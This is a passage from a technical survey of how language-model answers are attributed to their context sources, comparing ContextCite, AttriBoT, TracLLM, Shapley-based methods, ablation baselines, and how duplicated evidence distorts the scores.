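| The political party of the Australian politician Robert Askin | 0.0391, 0.0127, 0 | 1.04 |

The top source's score was 19 times as high for the summary as for the musician's name, but a user would not recognise this as 19 times the dependence. Part of the difference can come from length, because the log-probability of a statement is a sum over its tokens. If removing a source lowers the log-probability of each of 40 tokens by 0.86, the total falls by 34.4, although each token keeps 42 per cent of its former probability. A party's name has only a few tokens, so the log-probability of each would have to fall much further to reach that total.

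Scores also vary between models. For the question about the musician, the top score with the larger Llama-3-70B was 7.96, more than four times the smaller model's. For the news article, the larger model's top score was 26.3, lower than the smaller model's. The two models worded their answers differently, so their scores measure the probabilities of different texts.

Askin's score is also hard to interpret because it has two possible explanations. The model may have known his party from training and not needed the article, a possibility that Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn about. Or the article may have indicated his party many times, either by naming it or by describing his contests with Labor. If six sentences were each enough, a random half of the article would omit all six only once in 64 draws on average, and there would be a 60 per cent chance that none of 32 runs omitted them all. In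 that case, the answer would stay probable in every run, leaving no change for LASSO to attribute to any source. One source with a score of zero comes from a passage that mentions "Askin and the Liberals", which is consistent with both explanations.

Another run with the whole article removed would help to distinguish the two accounts. If the answer became improbable, the model needed the article, and the low scores came from overlap among its sentences. If the answer stayed probable, the model did not need the article, though the article might also have been enough to produce the answer. The formula's intercept, b, estimates the result for an empty context, but it extrapolates from contexts that are about half full, so it would be high under both accounts if the answer stayed probable in all 32 runs.

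Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to hold a few runs out of the fit and compute the LDS on them before trusting the scores for an answer. This check can expose a bad fit, but it helps less in a case like Askin's, because a rank correlation is mostly noise when the probabilities hardly change.

### Other methods and their costs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues put the cost of 32 runs at 32 times that of generating the answer, although the runs can take place in parallel. Three later methods try to reduce the cost of scoring a context or to find sources that simpler scores miss. They are AttriBoT, by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*; TracLLM, by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*; and TokenShapley, by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*. Their scores measure different things:

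| Method | What a score measures | Where the computation goes |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Average effect of a source over random subsets, in logits | 32 or more runs on shortened contexts |
| AttriBoT | Effect of removing one source from the full context, in log-probability | One run per source, made cheaper by shortcuts |
| TracLLM | Average of a source's largest effects | Several rounds of runs on groups of sources |
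| TokenShapley | A token's share in a nearest-neighbour vote | Comparisons between stored internal states |

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores, which normally need one run for every source. It stores and reuses the model's intermediate results for the text before the deleted sentence, since the deletion does not affect them. This halves the work in theory and made the calculation 1.6 times faster in practice. AttriBoT can also remove whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. On HotpotQA, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate scores.

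The last shortcut is to have a smaller model from the same family score the large model's answer. Scores from a model with 8 billion weights correlated at 0.94 with those from a model with 70 billion, and scores from a model with 1 billion correlated at 0.88. Liu and colleagues report that the combined shortcuts speed up scoring by more than 300 times, making it about 30 times faster than generating the answer.

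The AttriBoT paper measured accuracy by how well each method recovered the sources with unusually high leave-one-out scores under the large model. AttriBoT could match ContextCite on this measure with far less computation. But AttriBoT is designed to approximate leave-one-out scores, while ContextCite estimates a different quantity, so the result does not show which score better explains an answer.

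The smaller model's scores can also mislead an auditor. The two models' scores can correlate strongly even if one model's are consistently larger, and the smaller model may depend on the page for a fact that the larger one can state without it. An auditor who wants to know how much the large model's answer depended on the page should rerun the large model on the sources that matter, an option AttriBoT includes.

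TracLLM searches a long context for the K most influential texts. With 200 texts and K = 5, it could start with ten groups of 20, score each group, keep the best five and split each in half. It repeats this until five single texts remain, which takes about six rounds. It can score the groups with existing measures such as the Shapley value.

Wang and colleagues average only a text's largest effects, for example the top 20 per cent, because an influential text can have little effect in most combinations. In their example, the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie needs two texts together, one that compares Alice with Bob and another that compares Bob with Charlie. When they combine several scoring methods, they keep each text's highest score.

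Keeping only the largest effect suits an investigator who does not want to miss a responsible text. On one dataset, TracLLM found 89 per cent of the malicious texts that an attack had inserted. However, the scores no longer divide the credit for an answer among the sources. In the earlier two-source example, each source would score 0.85 in both the overlap and the joint-need case, so the two scores would add up to 1.70, while the joint effect is only 0.90.

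TokenShapley scores single tokens, so that users can trace the origin of one number or name. It stores the model's internal state just before each context token and compares these states with the state just before the answer token. It then predicts the next token from the closest matches. Xiao and colleagues compute exact Shapley values for this prediction in time proportional to the square of the number of tokens, and report accuracy gains of 11 to 23 per cent over earlier methods on two benchmarks.

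The Shapley values are exact for the vote but not for the language model, because the method never runs the model on a context with a token missing. They are therefore not context-ablation scores. A context token can receive a positive value only if it matches the answer token. In the earlier example of the bridge's fiftieth anniversary, the opening year on the page could not receive a positive value if each year is one token.

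*Tokengeist* (2026) traces statements to their sources in long conversations where a model acts as an agent. It adapts ContextCite by blocking the model's attention to a passage instead of deleting it, so the rest of the text keeps its position. It then recursively traces the passages it finds to earlier ones. Each use of ContextCite requires running the model over the conversation 64 times, while scores based on attention weights require one run.

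Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all leave-one-out values with a number of model evaluations that does not grow with the length of the context. Instead of either keeping or deleting each source, they give it a weight that can fade it out gradually. Starting from the full context, they calculate how the answer's log-probability would respond to changing all the weights at once in random directions. They then combine several of these calculations to estimate the value for each source.

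The number of evaluations needed for an error of ε is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better.

The guarantee depends on a condition called stability. A Taylor expansion describes the response to the weights as a sum of linear, quadratic and higher-order terms, and stability requires these terms to shrink fast enough. Each evaluation also needs derivatives from inside the model, whereas ContextCite needs only the probability of the answer.

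Their experiment is a small proof of concept, with 12 short paragraphs and a model with 1 billion weights. One paragraph contained the answer. They measured its effect exactly and applied the new method only to the other 11, where the terms did shrink. They note that removing each paragraph in turn may be faster for a context this short.

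## How the kind of removal and the quantity measured change a score

ContextCite deletes sentences from the context, while *Tokengeist* blocks the model's attention to them. These operations can give different scores for the same sentence and the same answer, even when both are done correctly. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove part of the input, which model behaviour to measure, and how to turn the measurements into a score for each part. They also built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining these choices.

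Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values summarise the measurements differently. Two leave-one-out scores for the same sentence can also differ if the experimenters chose different ablation baselines (what replaces the removed source) or different target quantities (the output whose change they measure).

### What takes the place of the removed text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which deletion changes the meaning of the remaining text. In the context, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He sometimes visits San Francisco." "He" refers to Charlie, but would refer to John if the sentence about Charlie were deleted. Suppose a user asked who visits San Francisco and the model answered "Charlie". Deleting that sentence would make the answer much less likely, partly because Charlie's name is gone and partly because the text now means that John visits San Francisco.

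A placeholder such as "[sentence removed]" shows that text is missing, but John is still the only person named before "He". Attention masking leaves the sentence in place but stops other tokens from drawing information from it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses masking because deletion shifts the positions of later tokens and requires tokenizing the text again. Masking may not solve the pronoun problem, though. If it applies while the model reads the context, John is still the only earlier name available when the model processes "He". If it starts when the model begins to answer, the internal state for "He" may already contain information about Charlie.

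The experimenter could instead swap in a different fact, for example that Charlie lives in Denver. "He" would still refer to Charlie. But if the question is where Charlie lives, the new fact can itself change the model's answer. Suppose the model also learned in training that he lives in New York. After deletion it might still answer "New York", for a score near zero, and after the swap it might answer "Denver", for a high score. Both scores would be right, because the model could answer without the sentence but would change its answer if the sentence named a different city.

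| Ablation baseline | What the model reads | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text | The change if the author had left the sentence out |
| Placeholder | A filler in the sentence's place | The change if the filler had stood there |
| Attention mask | The same text, with one sentence out of reach | The change if the model could not draw on the sentence |
| Swap | A different fact in the same place | The change if the source had stated that fact |

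Deleting a page shows whether taking it down would help fix a wrong answer, and swapping in the correct fact shows whether correcting the page would. The overlap calculation for the bridge's architect treated a corrected page as if it were absent. But a page with the right name might also override the error in the model's weights, which only a swap would show.

### Placeholders and masks are not always neutral

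A placeholder can affect the output by itself. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) looks for a placeholder that brings a model's output close to zero. With an input of 100 identical tokens, the output was 0.07 for the mask token and 1.12 for the padding token. With a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so neither placeholder worked. The paper attributes the difference to the model having learned during training to fill in words behind the mask token.

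Most chatbots have no token that represents missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to predict the next token never learn to read padding or a vector of zeros that way. Researchers therefore use other tokens as substitutes. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the end-of-sequence token as its reference, and limits its claims of support and opposition to that reference. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) avoids such markers because they can attract attention regardless of the text's content, and uses padding tokens instead. In Qwen models, however, the padding token is also the end-of-sequence token.

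The effect of an attention mask also depends on when it is applied. A model distributes its attention over earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1. Liaw and colleagues remove a token before the model calculates these shares, so the other tokens' shares grow to keep the total at 1. If three tokens have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the largest this way leaves 0.6 and 0.4. Setting the 0.5 to zero afterwards would leave 0.3 and 0.2, a weaker signal than the model ever received in training.

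### Comparisons of baselines on the same text

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) removed the same randomly chosen tokens in five ways. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models they had trained to classify text, using ten copies of each model for each of two tasks. Attention masking and the mask token preserved accuracy best. When BERT judged whether film reviews were positive, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with tokens replaced by zeros than with the mask token. For RoBERTa on the same task, accuracy was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with attention masking.

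Because the missing tokens were the same, Hase and colleagues attribute these gaps to how unfamiliar the altered inputs were to the model. That explanation is less convincing for their fifth method, which averages predictions over plausible replacement words and was often more than 10 points below the best. A plausible replacement can reverse the meaning of a review, which may be why accuracy fell.

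Hase and colleagues object to scoring a model on unfamiliar inputs because people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data. A model's response to a kind of input it never saw also depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. They accept that a drop after removal is a real effect of the removal on that model. To make such inputs familiar, they trained additional models on inputs with most tokens removed. Accuracy after removal rose by up to 22.9 points, the differences between removal methods almost disappeared, and accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average. A developer can train a model this way, but an auditor can't use this fix on a finished model because retraining would produce a different model.

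The choice of baseline also affects scores for newer language models. *ICE* (2026) compares deletion with infilling, which puts retrieved text in the gap, and measures how faithful an explanation is by a "win rate". On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention-based explanations of Llama-3.2 had a win rate of 86.4 per cent under deletion and 42.6 per cent under infilling. On long film reviews, the same model's rate was higher under infilling, at 91.8 per cent compared with 71.3 per cent under deletion. The paper suggests that deleting most of a long review leaves badly damaged text, while infilling keeps the review's natural length.

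Changing the baseline doesn't always change the conclusion. *Jacobian Scopes* repeated a full benchmark with padding tokens in place of zeros, and its methods kept their ranking against rival methods on Llama and Qwen models. But padding and zeros are both uninformative fillers of the same length, so this was a milder test than switching from deletion to replacement with real text.

A score from a swap also depends on what replaces the original. *Beyond Importance* (2026) swapped the outputs of a model's internal components rather than passages of context. The sensitivity score at one attention layer was 0.044 when the replacement came from a matched example of the same task and 0.083 when it came from a different task.

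*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages over deletion, attention masking and a mask token to reduce the dependence on a single baseline. This is reasonable for comparing explanation methods. But if a single answer scores 0.9 under one baseline and 0.1 under another, the average of 0.5 doesn't describe the effect of either change, and the two separate scores would be more informative.

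### The same removal in different quantities

Suppose removing one source lowers the probability of an answer from 0.999 to 0.99, and removing another lowers the probability of a different answer from 0.5 to 0.1. Which answer depended more on its source?

| Target quantity | Fall from 0.999 to 0.99 | Fall from 0.5 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.009 | 0.4 |
| Log-probability | 0.009 | 1.61 |
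| Logit | 2.31 | 2.20 |
| Correctness of the most probable answer | No change | Possibly no change |

In log-probability, the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 is about 178 times as large as the fall from 0.999 to 0.99. In logits, the two are nearly equal, because the odds shrink ninefold in the first case and about tenfold in the second, from 999:1 to 99:1. A single user would hardly notice the fall from 0.999 to 0.99, but a service that answered the question a million times would give about 10,000 wrong answers instead of 1,000.

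Correctness might not change in either case if the model always gives its most probable answer. An answer with a probability of 0.1 can still be the most probable if the other 0.9 is spread over many alternatives. If the software instead picks answers at random according to their probabilities, the share of correct answers falls from 50 to 10 per cent.

Log-probabilities and logits always rank single removals from the context in the same order for a given answer, because both rise with probability. They can disagree when an auditor compares different answers, or when a method averages over many subsets of the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their scores to logits but test them partly by the fall in log-probability, so the test and the scores measure slightly different things.

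The quantity measured can also favour one method over another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method that directly measures the effect of zeroing each feature should in theory be unbeatable when the test measures the change in probability. That advantage may shrink when the test counts only how often the predicted category changes.

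All these quantities concern an answer the model has already given. An experimenter can also have the model write a new answer after the removal and measure its similarity to the original. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared both approaches on the same summaries and answers. They averaged the log-probability over the tokens of the original answer, which reduces the effect of length, and also tried several measures of text similarity. Scores based on log-probability ranked the parts of the input clearly differently from scores based on similarity. The similarity measures also differed from one another. Rankings from BERTScore and from a measure built on a summarisation model had a correlation of 0.75 on news summaries and 0.83 on questions about short passages.

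When Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked text and measured the effect on three quantities, the log-probability scores did well on all three. They recommend log-probability where it is available. But in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at one company, significantly more people thought that BERTScore explained the summaries better. The researchers caution that the survey measures how faithful an explanation seems, not how faithful it is. Practitioners may find changes in meaning easier to recognise than changes in the probability of exact words.

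### Measures of the whole answer distribution

A source can change the probabilities of a model's other possible answers without changing the probability of the answer it gave. Suppose the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with a page, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 without it. If the model gave the first answer, every score based on that answer alone is zero, but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole distributions, is 0.42. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) includes two methods that replace a sentence with end markers. One measures the fall in the answer's log-probability, and the other measures the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary.

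Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, build two scores on this divergence. For a context c, a question q(e) about an entity e such as a person or place, and possible answers a, they define:

- Persuasion score: ψ(c, q(e)) = Σₐ p(a | c, q(e)) × log[p(a | c, q(e)) / p(a | q(e))]
- Susceptibility score: χ(q(e)) = Σ_c p(c) × ψ(c, q(e))

The persuasion score measures how far one context moves the model's answers. The susceptibility score averages this over contexts to measure how easily the answers about an entity can be moved. Formally, p(a | q(e)) is an average over contexts, so the ablation baseline is a typical context rather than an empty one.

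In an invented example, one context places a company's head office in Oslo and another, equally likely, places it in Bergen. If the model has learned nothing about the company, it might give a probability of 0.9 to whichever city the context names. The average probability is then 0.5 for each city, and each context has a persuasion score of 0.37, which is also the susceptibility score. If the company is well known, the model might give Oslo a probability of 0.9 after the Oslo context and 0.8 after the Bergen context, which makes the susceptibility score 0.01.

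Du and colleagues tested six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, on 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages. For each kind, they used 50 real entities, 50 invented ones and 600 short contexts. They expected real entities to be less susceptible because the model could already know about them. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, real entities were significantly less susceptible for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions and 61 with yes–no questions. The smallest model showed no significant difference. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was only −0.23. Rare entities could have high or low scores, while common ones rarely had high scores, so familiarity seems to set an upper limit on susceptibility more than it determines the exact score.

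To save computation, Du and colleagues used only next-token probabilities. They acknowledge that this is a problem when two answers begin with the same token. A context that changed the answer from "New York" to "New Delhi" might then receive a persuasion score near zero.

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, propose a coherent persuasion score that covers whole answers. They sample ten answers with the context and ten without it, and use another model to group answers with the same meaning. They then average the token probabilities within each group and compare every group without the context to every group with it:

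CP(c) = [1/(R × U)] × Σᵣ Σᵤ KL(pᵣ, pᵤ)

Here R is the number of groups without the context and U is the number with it. Grouping reduces the effect of rewording. But if the model gives the same two groups of answers with and without the context, the score is positive even though the context has changed nothing, because the formula also compares each group with the other one. The formula also gives a group with one answer the same weight as a group with nine. A high score can therefore reflect varied answers as well as an effective context.

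Marjanović and colleagues applied the score to static facts, temporal facts that change over time, and disputable facts on which Wikipedia editors disagree. For static and temporal facts, they created conflicting contexts by swapping the answer in a Wikipedia passage for a similar entity. They also counted how often a model gave up its earlier answer for the one in the context. For Llama-2, the results were:

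| | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the context's answer | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Coherent persuasion score | 6.87 | 6.59 | 5.60 |

Both measures are highest for static facts, which supports the paper's conclusion that context changes a model's answers most easily for facts that never change. The model switched more often on disputable facts than on temporal ones, but its persuasion score was lower for disputable facts. Mistral and Qwen2 showed the same reversal, so which facts rank as harder to update depends on the measure used.

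For Llama-2 on temporal facts, the coherent persuasion score rose slightly with the subject's popularity (a correlation of 0.10), whereas Du and colleagues found lower susceptibility for more familiar entities. The studies used different models, contexts, measures of familiarity and scores, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

### What a reproducible score has to state

Some choices that affect a score are easy to overlook because they look like software details. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examines tests that replace single letters of DNA with a placeholder. In a model whose tokens span several letters, replacing 20 to 50 letters made the input 28 to 67 per cent longer in tokens, so the result reflected both the loss of evidence and a change in how the model split the text. The paper proposes making a check for this a reporting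 requirement. Language models also differ in how they split text, so an auditor comparing two of them has to check that the same edit removes the same text from both.

Normalizing scores can hide the size of an effect. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* extends AttriBoT by setting negative scores to zero and dividing the rest by their total. With k passages, a passage counts as in-context support if its share is at least 1/k. If only one passage has a positive score, its share is 100 per cent, whether removing it lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.99 to 0.97 or from 0.99 to 0.01.

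For another researcher to reproduce a context-ablation score, a report has to state:

- the exact model, question, context and answer, and how the experimenter divided the context into sources;
- the ablation baseline, including the text of any placeholder or swap, or where an attention mask applies and whether the remaining shares add up to 1;
- the target quantity, and whether it is a sum or an average over tokens;
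- which other sources were present, and how the method combined and rescaled the results.

If the model writes new answers, the report should also give the sampling settings and the rule for judging the answers. Marjanović and colleagues, for example, count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of shared wording, is above 0.3. For a persuasion score, the report should give the set of contexts and the order of the two distributions. The KL divergence from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to an even split is 0.37, but 0.51 in the other direction.

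## Experiments with the same evidence in several places

The other sources affect an ablation's result most when some of them state the same fact as the ablated source. In the overlap case of the bridge example, each source had a leave-one-out score of only 0.05 because the other could replace it. Ordinary documents often repeat facts this way. For example, a report may give the same number in a chart, in the text and in the summary.

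*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 420 questions from two benchmarks of long documents with charts and tables. Each benchmark marks the region that contains the evidence for an answer. Yuan and colleagues call another region a strict copy if, on its own, it gives the same value for the same entity. "Fully 92%" is a strict copy of "92%", but "about a third" is not one of "33%".

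In the test sample from the first benchmark, MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5 per cent of the questions had a strict copy outside the marked region. In the second, MMDocRAG, 28 per cent had an unmarked quote that supplied a required fact by itself. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had one. A language model did the labelling, and two human reviewers checked some of the labels. For each benchmark, they checked 15 questions that the model had labelled as having no copies, and both reviewers found copies in 2 of them, so the true rates may be closer to a third.

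### Masking one region and masking every copy

The masking experiment uses a separate set of 157 fact units, each a single fact that an answer requires. Of these, 59 have copies, and the other 98 are controls whose key words or numbers appear only in the marked region. In the main comparison, each model receives six pages, which include the marked region, any copy on another page, and some distracting pages. This comparison excludes three fact units because their copies are on the same page as the marked region.

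Yuan and colleagues compare three conditions. In one, nothing is masked. In another, grey boxes cover the marked region, and in the last they cover that region and all its copies. The redundancy effect is the share of originally correct answers that survive the loss of the marked region but not the loss of every copy:

redundancy effect = P(correct without the marked region, and wrong without any copy | correct with nothing masked)

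Three of the models read images of the pages, and Qwen3-4B read their text.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts with copies, answered correctly with nothing masked | 29 | 26 | 32 | 25 |
| Still correct without the marked region | 86.2% | 76.9% | 93.8% | 76.0% |
| Still correct without any copy | 31.0% | 30.8% | 53.1% | 20.0% |
| Redundancy effect | 55.2% | 46.2% | 40.6% | 56.0% |
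| Controls still correct without the marked region | 15.7% | 20.4% | 33.3% | 11.4% |

For about half of the correct answers, masking only the marked region left the answer unchanged, but masking every copy of the fact changed it. The first test alone would suggest that these answers did not depend on the fact. The samples are small, and the 95 per cent interval for Qwen2.5-VL runs from 37 to 75 per cent. But every model's interval is above 22 per cent, while masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4 to 10 per cent of answers.

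Qwen3-4B's results also give a direct estimate of the interaction. The model kept 76 per cent of its correct answers without the marked region, 76 per cent without the copies, and 20 per cent without either. The calculation includes only answers that were correct with everything visible, so its first term is 1, and the interaction is 1 − 0.76 − 0.76 + 0.20 = −0.32. The negative sign indicates overlap, as in the example of the bridge's architect.

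Before running the models, Yuan and colleagues set a validity check. Of the controls that a model could not answer without the document, at most 20 per cent should survive masking of the marked region. InternVL3 narrowly failed with 20.4 per cent, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed with 28.4 per cent. In most of the surviving cases, the fact was still available elsewhere in the input, for example in a picture, so these supposed controls had copies too. These answers survive both masks, so they cannot inflate the redundancy effect, but they make the figures for "without any copy" too high to serve as estimates of what the models could answer without the evidence.

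Masking one region tests whether that region was necessary, and masking every copy tests whether the answer depended on the fact. Neither shows which copy the model read, because models that read different copies could produce the same results under every mask.

### What ContextCite does with copies

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite with Qwen3-4B on the same pages, using 128 random ablations of text blocks. The highest-ranked marked block had an average rank of 2.7 for controls and 13.0 for facts with copies, where its score was about a third as high. The marked block and its copies together had a total score about equal to that of the marked block in a control, so ContextCite had divided the credit among them.

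This division occurs because a block with copies can affect the answer only in runs that delete all the other copies. If each of m copies is sufficient on its own and stays in the context half the time, the others are all deleted in an average of one in every 2^(m−1) runs. With enough runs and no LASSO penalty, each copy's weight is therefore the full effect divided by 2^(m−1), whereas its Shapley value is the full effect divided by m.

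| Number of sufficient copies | Shapley value of each | ContextCite weight of each | Sum of the ContextCite weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/32 | 3/16 |

An auditor who finds the copies and adds up their weights recovers the full effect when there are two copies, but less than a fifth of it when there are six. The measured scores are also noisy. The rank correlation between block scores from 64 and from 128 ablations was only 0.46, so Yuan and colleagues report averages and draw no conclusions about single answers. They did not adjust the scores for answer length, so the difference in rank is better evidence than the difference in size.

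### Benchmarks that leave out the difficult cases

Some benchmarks use masking to decide which region counts as the correct source. DocAttriBench masks each element of a page in turn and selects the one whose removal makes the answer least probable. It then discards ambiguous cases, including those where the page repeats the information. Yuan and colleagues labelled 145 single-page questions from the collection DocAttriBench draws on. DocAttriBench had kept 11 of the 30 questions where the page repeated the information (37 per cent), compared with 78 of the other 115 (68 per cent).

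Questions with copies of the evidence made up 21 per cent of the labelled questions but only 12 per cent of those in the benchmark. This gap appeared for every type of evidence, but Yuan and colleagues did not have the filtering records, so they cannot be sure that the filter caused it. The regions marked in the benchmark are usually right, as 40 of the 45 boxes that the researchers could check covered the evidence. However, an attribution method can do well on such a benchmark partly because it contains fewer questions of the kind on which single-region masking fails.

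Copies could also cause a system that checks answers by masking to withhold correct ones. EVICT masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer doesn't change. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the marked region, this rule would withhold 86 per cent of its correct answers about facts with copies, compared with 16 per cent for the controls. In practice, only 18 per cent of the regions the model cited overlapped any statement of the fact, so Yuan and colleagues draw no conclusion about deployed systems.

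### A controlled case with cloned agents

Leave-one-out scores fail in the same way when the sources are agents, which are language models that each do part of a task. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) reports an experiment in which three agents answer separate parts of a medical question and their combined answer is scored against a list of criteria. Over 50 cases, the rank correlation between leave-one-out scores and exact Shapley values was 0.575, but it was 0.000 when each agent had an identical clone. Removing an agent makes no difference if its clone supplies the same content, so every agent gets a leave-one-out score of zero and the scores give no ranking to compare with the Shapley values.

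The test uses the Shapley value as the standard of comparison, so it shows only that two rules for assigning credit disagree. Leave-one-out still correctly measures the effect of removing one agent, which is zero. The test also provides little evidence about the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues report identical figures for the other methods with and without clones, so they appear not to have run those methods again.

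Their own method, SLIC, uses a language model to work out from a single run which agents would have been sufficient. It can miss overlap too. In one case, two agents each identified a skin disease, and SLIC credited only one.

### Removing the copies together

If copies hide one another's effects, one remedy is to remove them as a group, which requires finding them first. Yuan and colleagues have a model write down the fact a region supplies, search the document for passages that might repeat it, and ask the model whether each passage states the same fact by itself. They then mask the region and every passage the model confirms. This takes one short model call per candidate passage, plus one new answer with the whole group masked.

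For the three smaller models, 76 to 86 per cent of correct answers survived when the researchers masked only the marked region. Survival fell to 32 to 38 per cent when they also masked the detected copies, and to 20 to 24 per cent when they instead masked every block that contained a labelled copy. Masking the detected copies thus produced about 78 per cent of the drop that masking the labelled copies did. Masking the same amount of unrelated text instead of the detected copies changed survival by less than 5 points, so the loss of context does not explain the result.

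A simpler rule masks every block that contains the key words or numbers. It left even fewer answers correct (8 to 21 per cent), but it masked three times as much of the page. Only 27 per cent of the extra blocks contained a copy, compared with 61 per cent for the verified groups. The simpler rule also changed the correctness of 9.5 per cent of the controls, compared with 3.3 per cent for the verified groups. A drop in accuracy after such broad masking is therefore weaker evidence that the answer depended on that fact.

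A group score does not shrink when someone adds another copy, provided the search finds it. But the search found only 55 per cent of the pages with copies, even after a reviewer corrected the labels, and one missed copy can be enough to keep an answer correct. The result also depends on what counts as the same fact. Under the strict definition, a passage that rounds 33 per cent to "about a third" would stay in the context, although it might be enough for the model to answer correctly.

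### Shapley values and the reward for copying

Shapley values give duplicate sources some credit, but computing them exactly takes a lot of computation. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) look for a less computationally demanding way to decide how much to pay publishers whose pages a search engine uses in its answers. In their method, a language model divides the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. For each point, the value of a set of sources is the highest rating in the set. With this rule, the exact Shapley values can be computed easily by sorting the ratings, without testing subsets.

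Suppose three sources have ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for one key point. All three split the first 0.3, so each gets 0.1. The two higher-rated sources split the remaining 0.6, so each gets another 0.3. The final values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to the best rating, 0.9.

On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need facts from two documents, MaxShapley used 5.4 per cent of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values from newly generated answers. Its top-ranked sources closely matched those that human annotators considered relevant, with an overlap of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for a similar match. The exact values are an imperfect standard, because the language model that judged the answers gave two answers with the same meaning average scores of 0.3 and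 1.0.

MaxShapley's scores are corroborative because the method never removes a source to observe the effect. If a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a page that agrees still receives full credit. The method also rates each source separately, so it cannot represent a key point that two pages establish only together, such as who was mayor when the bridge opened.

It also does not remove the incentive to copy. If the publisher of the first source in the example posts a duplicate, three sources have a rating of 0.9 and receive 0.275 each. The publisher's total rises from 0.4 to 0.55, while its equally rated competitor falls from 0.4 to 0.275. Any Shapley method that treats the duplicate as a separate source has this problem, because it gives equal shares to sources with equal roles. Patel and colleagues consider a variant that gives extra credit when several sources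 agree, and warn that it may first require removing or grouping copies. The example shows that the basic version needs the same precaution when the scores determine payments.

### Fitting the interactions

Another approach is to add the missing interaction terms to the formula. If the sources in the bridge example were two passages, A and B, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, the probability of the answer would be:

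- Overlap: 0.05 + 0.85A + 0.85B − 0.80AB
- Joint need: 0.05 + 0.05A + 0.05B + 0.80AB

The sign of the last term distinguishes two cases that ContextCite and the Shapley value score the same. The difficulty is that there are many possible terms, since a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and more than 150,000 groups of three.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing every group by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It chooses the masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so that the pattern of changes in the output identifies the groups that matter. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds that "never" and "fails" act as a pair, while methods that ignore interactions score each word separately. Across several datasets, its formula predicted the output under random masks up to 20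 per cent better than those methods.

This method needs many runs, about 20,000 for 100 sources. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number about tenfold. It also relies on the fact that when a large group of sources has a strong interaction, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees are good at learning this pattern, so *ProxySPEX* fits trees to the model's outputs and reads the interactions off the trees. Its formula predicted outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than LASSO, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew. For a context of 98 sentences, its experiments would use 1,300 to 5,200 runs, compared with ContextCite's 32.

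The interactions still depend on how the experimenter divides the context. If experimenters treat a paragraph with two copies of the evidence as one source, they cannot measure an interaction between the copies. If they divide the same paragraph into sentences, a negative interaction appears, although the model and the text are the same.

Many copies are also harder to detect than two. SPEX and ProxySPEX use formulas whose terms depend on whether an odd or even number of the sources in a group is missing. When two copies of a fact are each sufficient on their own, the fact's effect appears in three of these terms, each a quarter the size of the full effect. With six copies, it appears in 63 terms, each 1/64 the size of the full effect, which conflicts with the assumption that a few large interactions drive the output.

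More runs help because they give more chances to remove every copy at once. Among 5,200 random masks, about 80 would remove all the copies if there were six, but only about one would if there were twelve. An experimenter who already knows where the copies are can remove them all in a single run.

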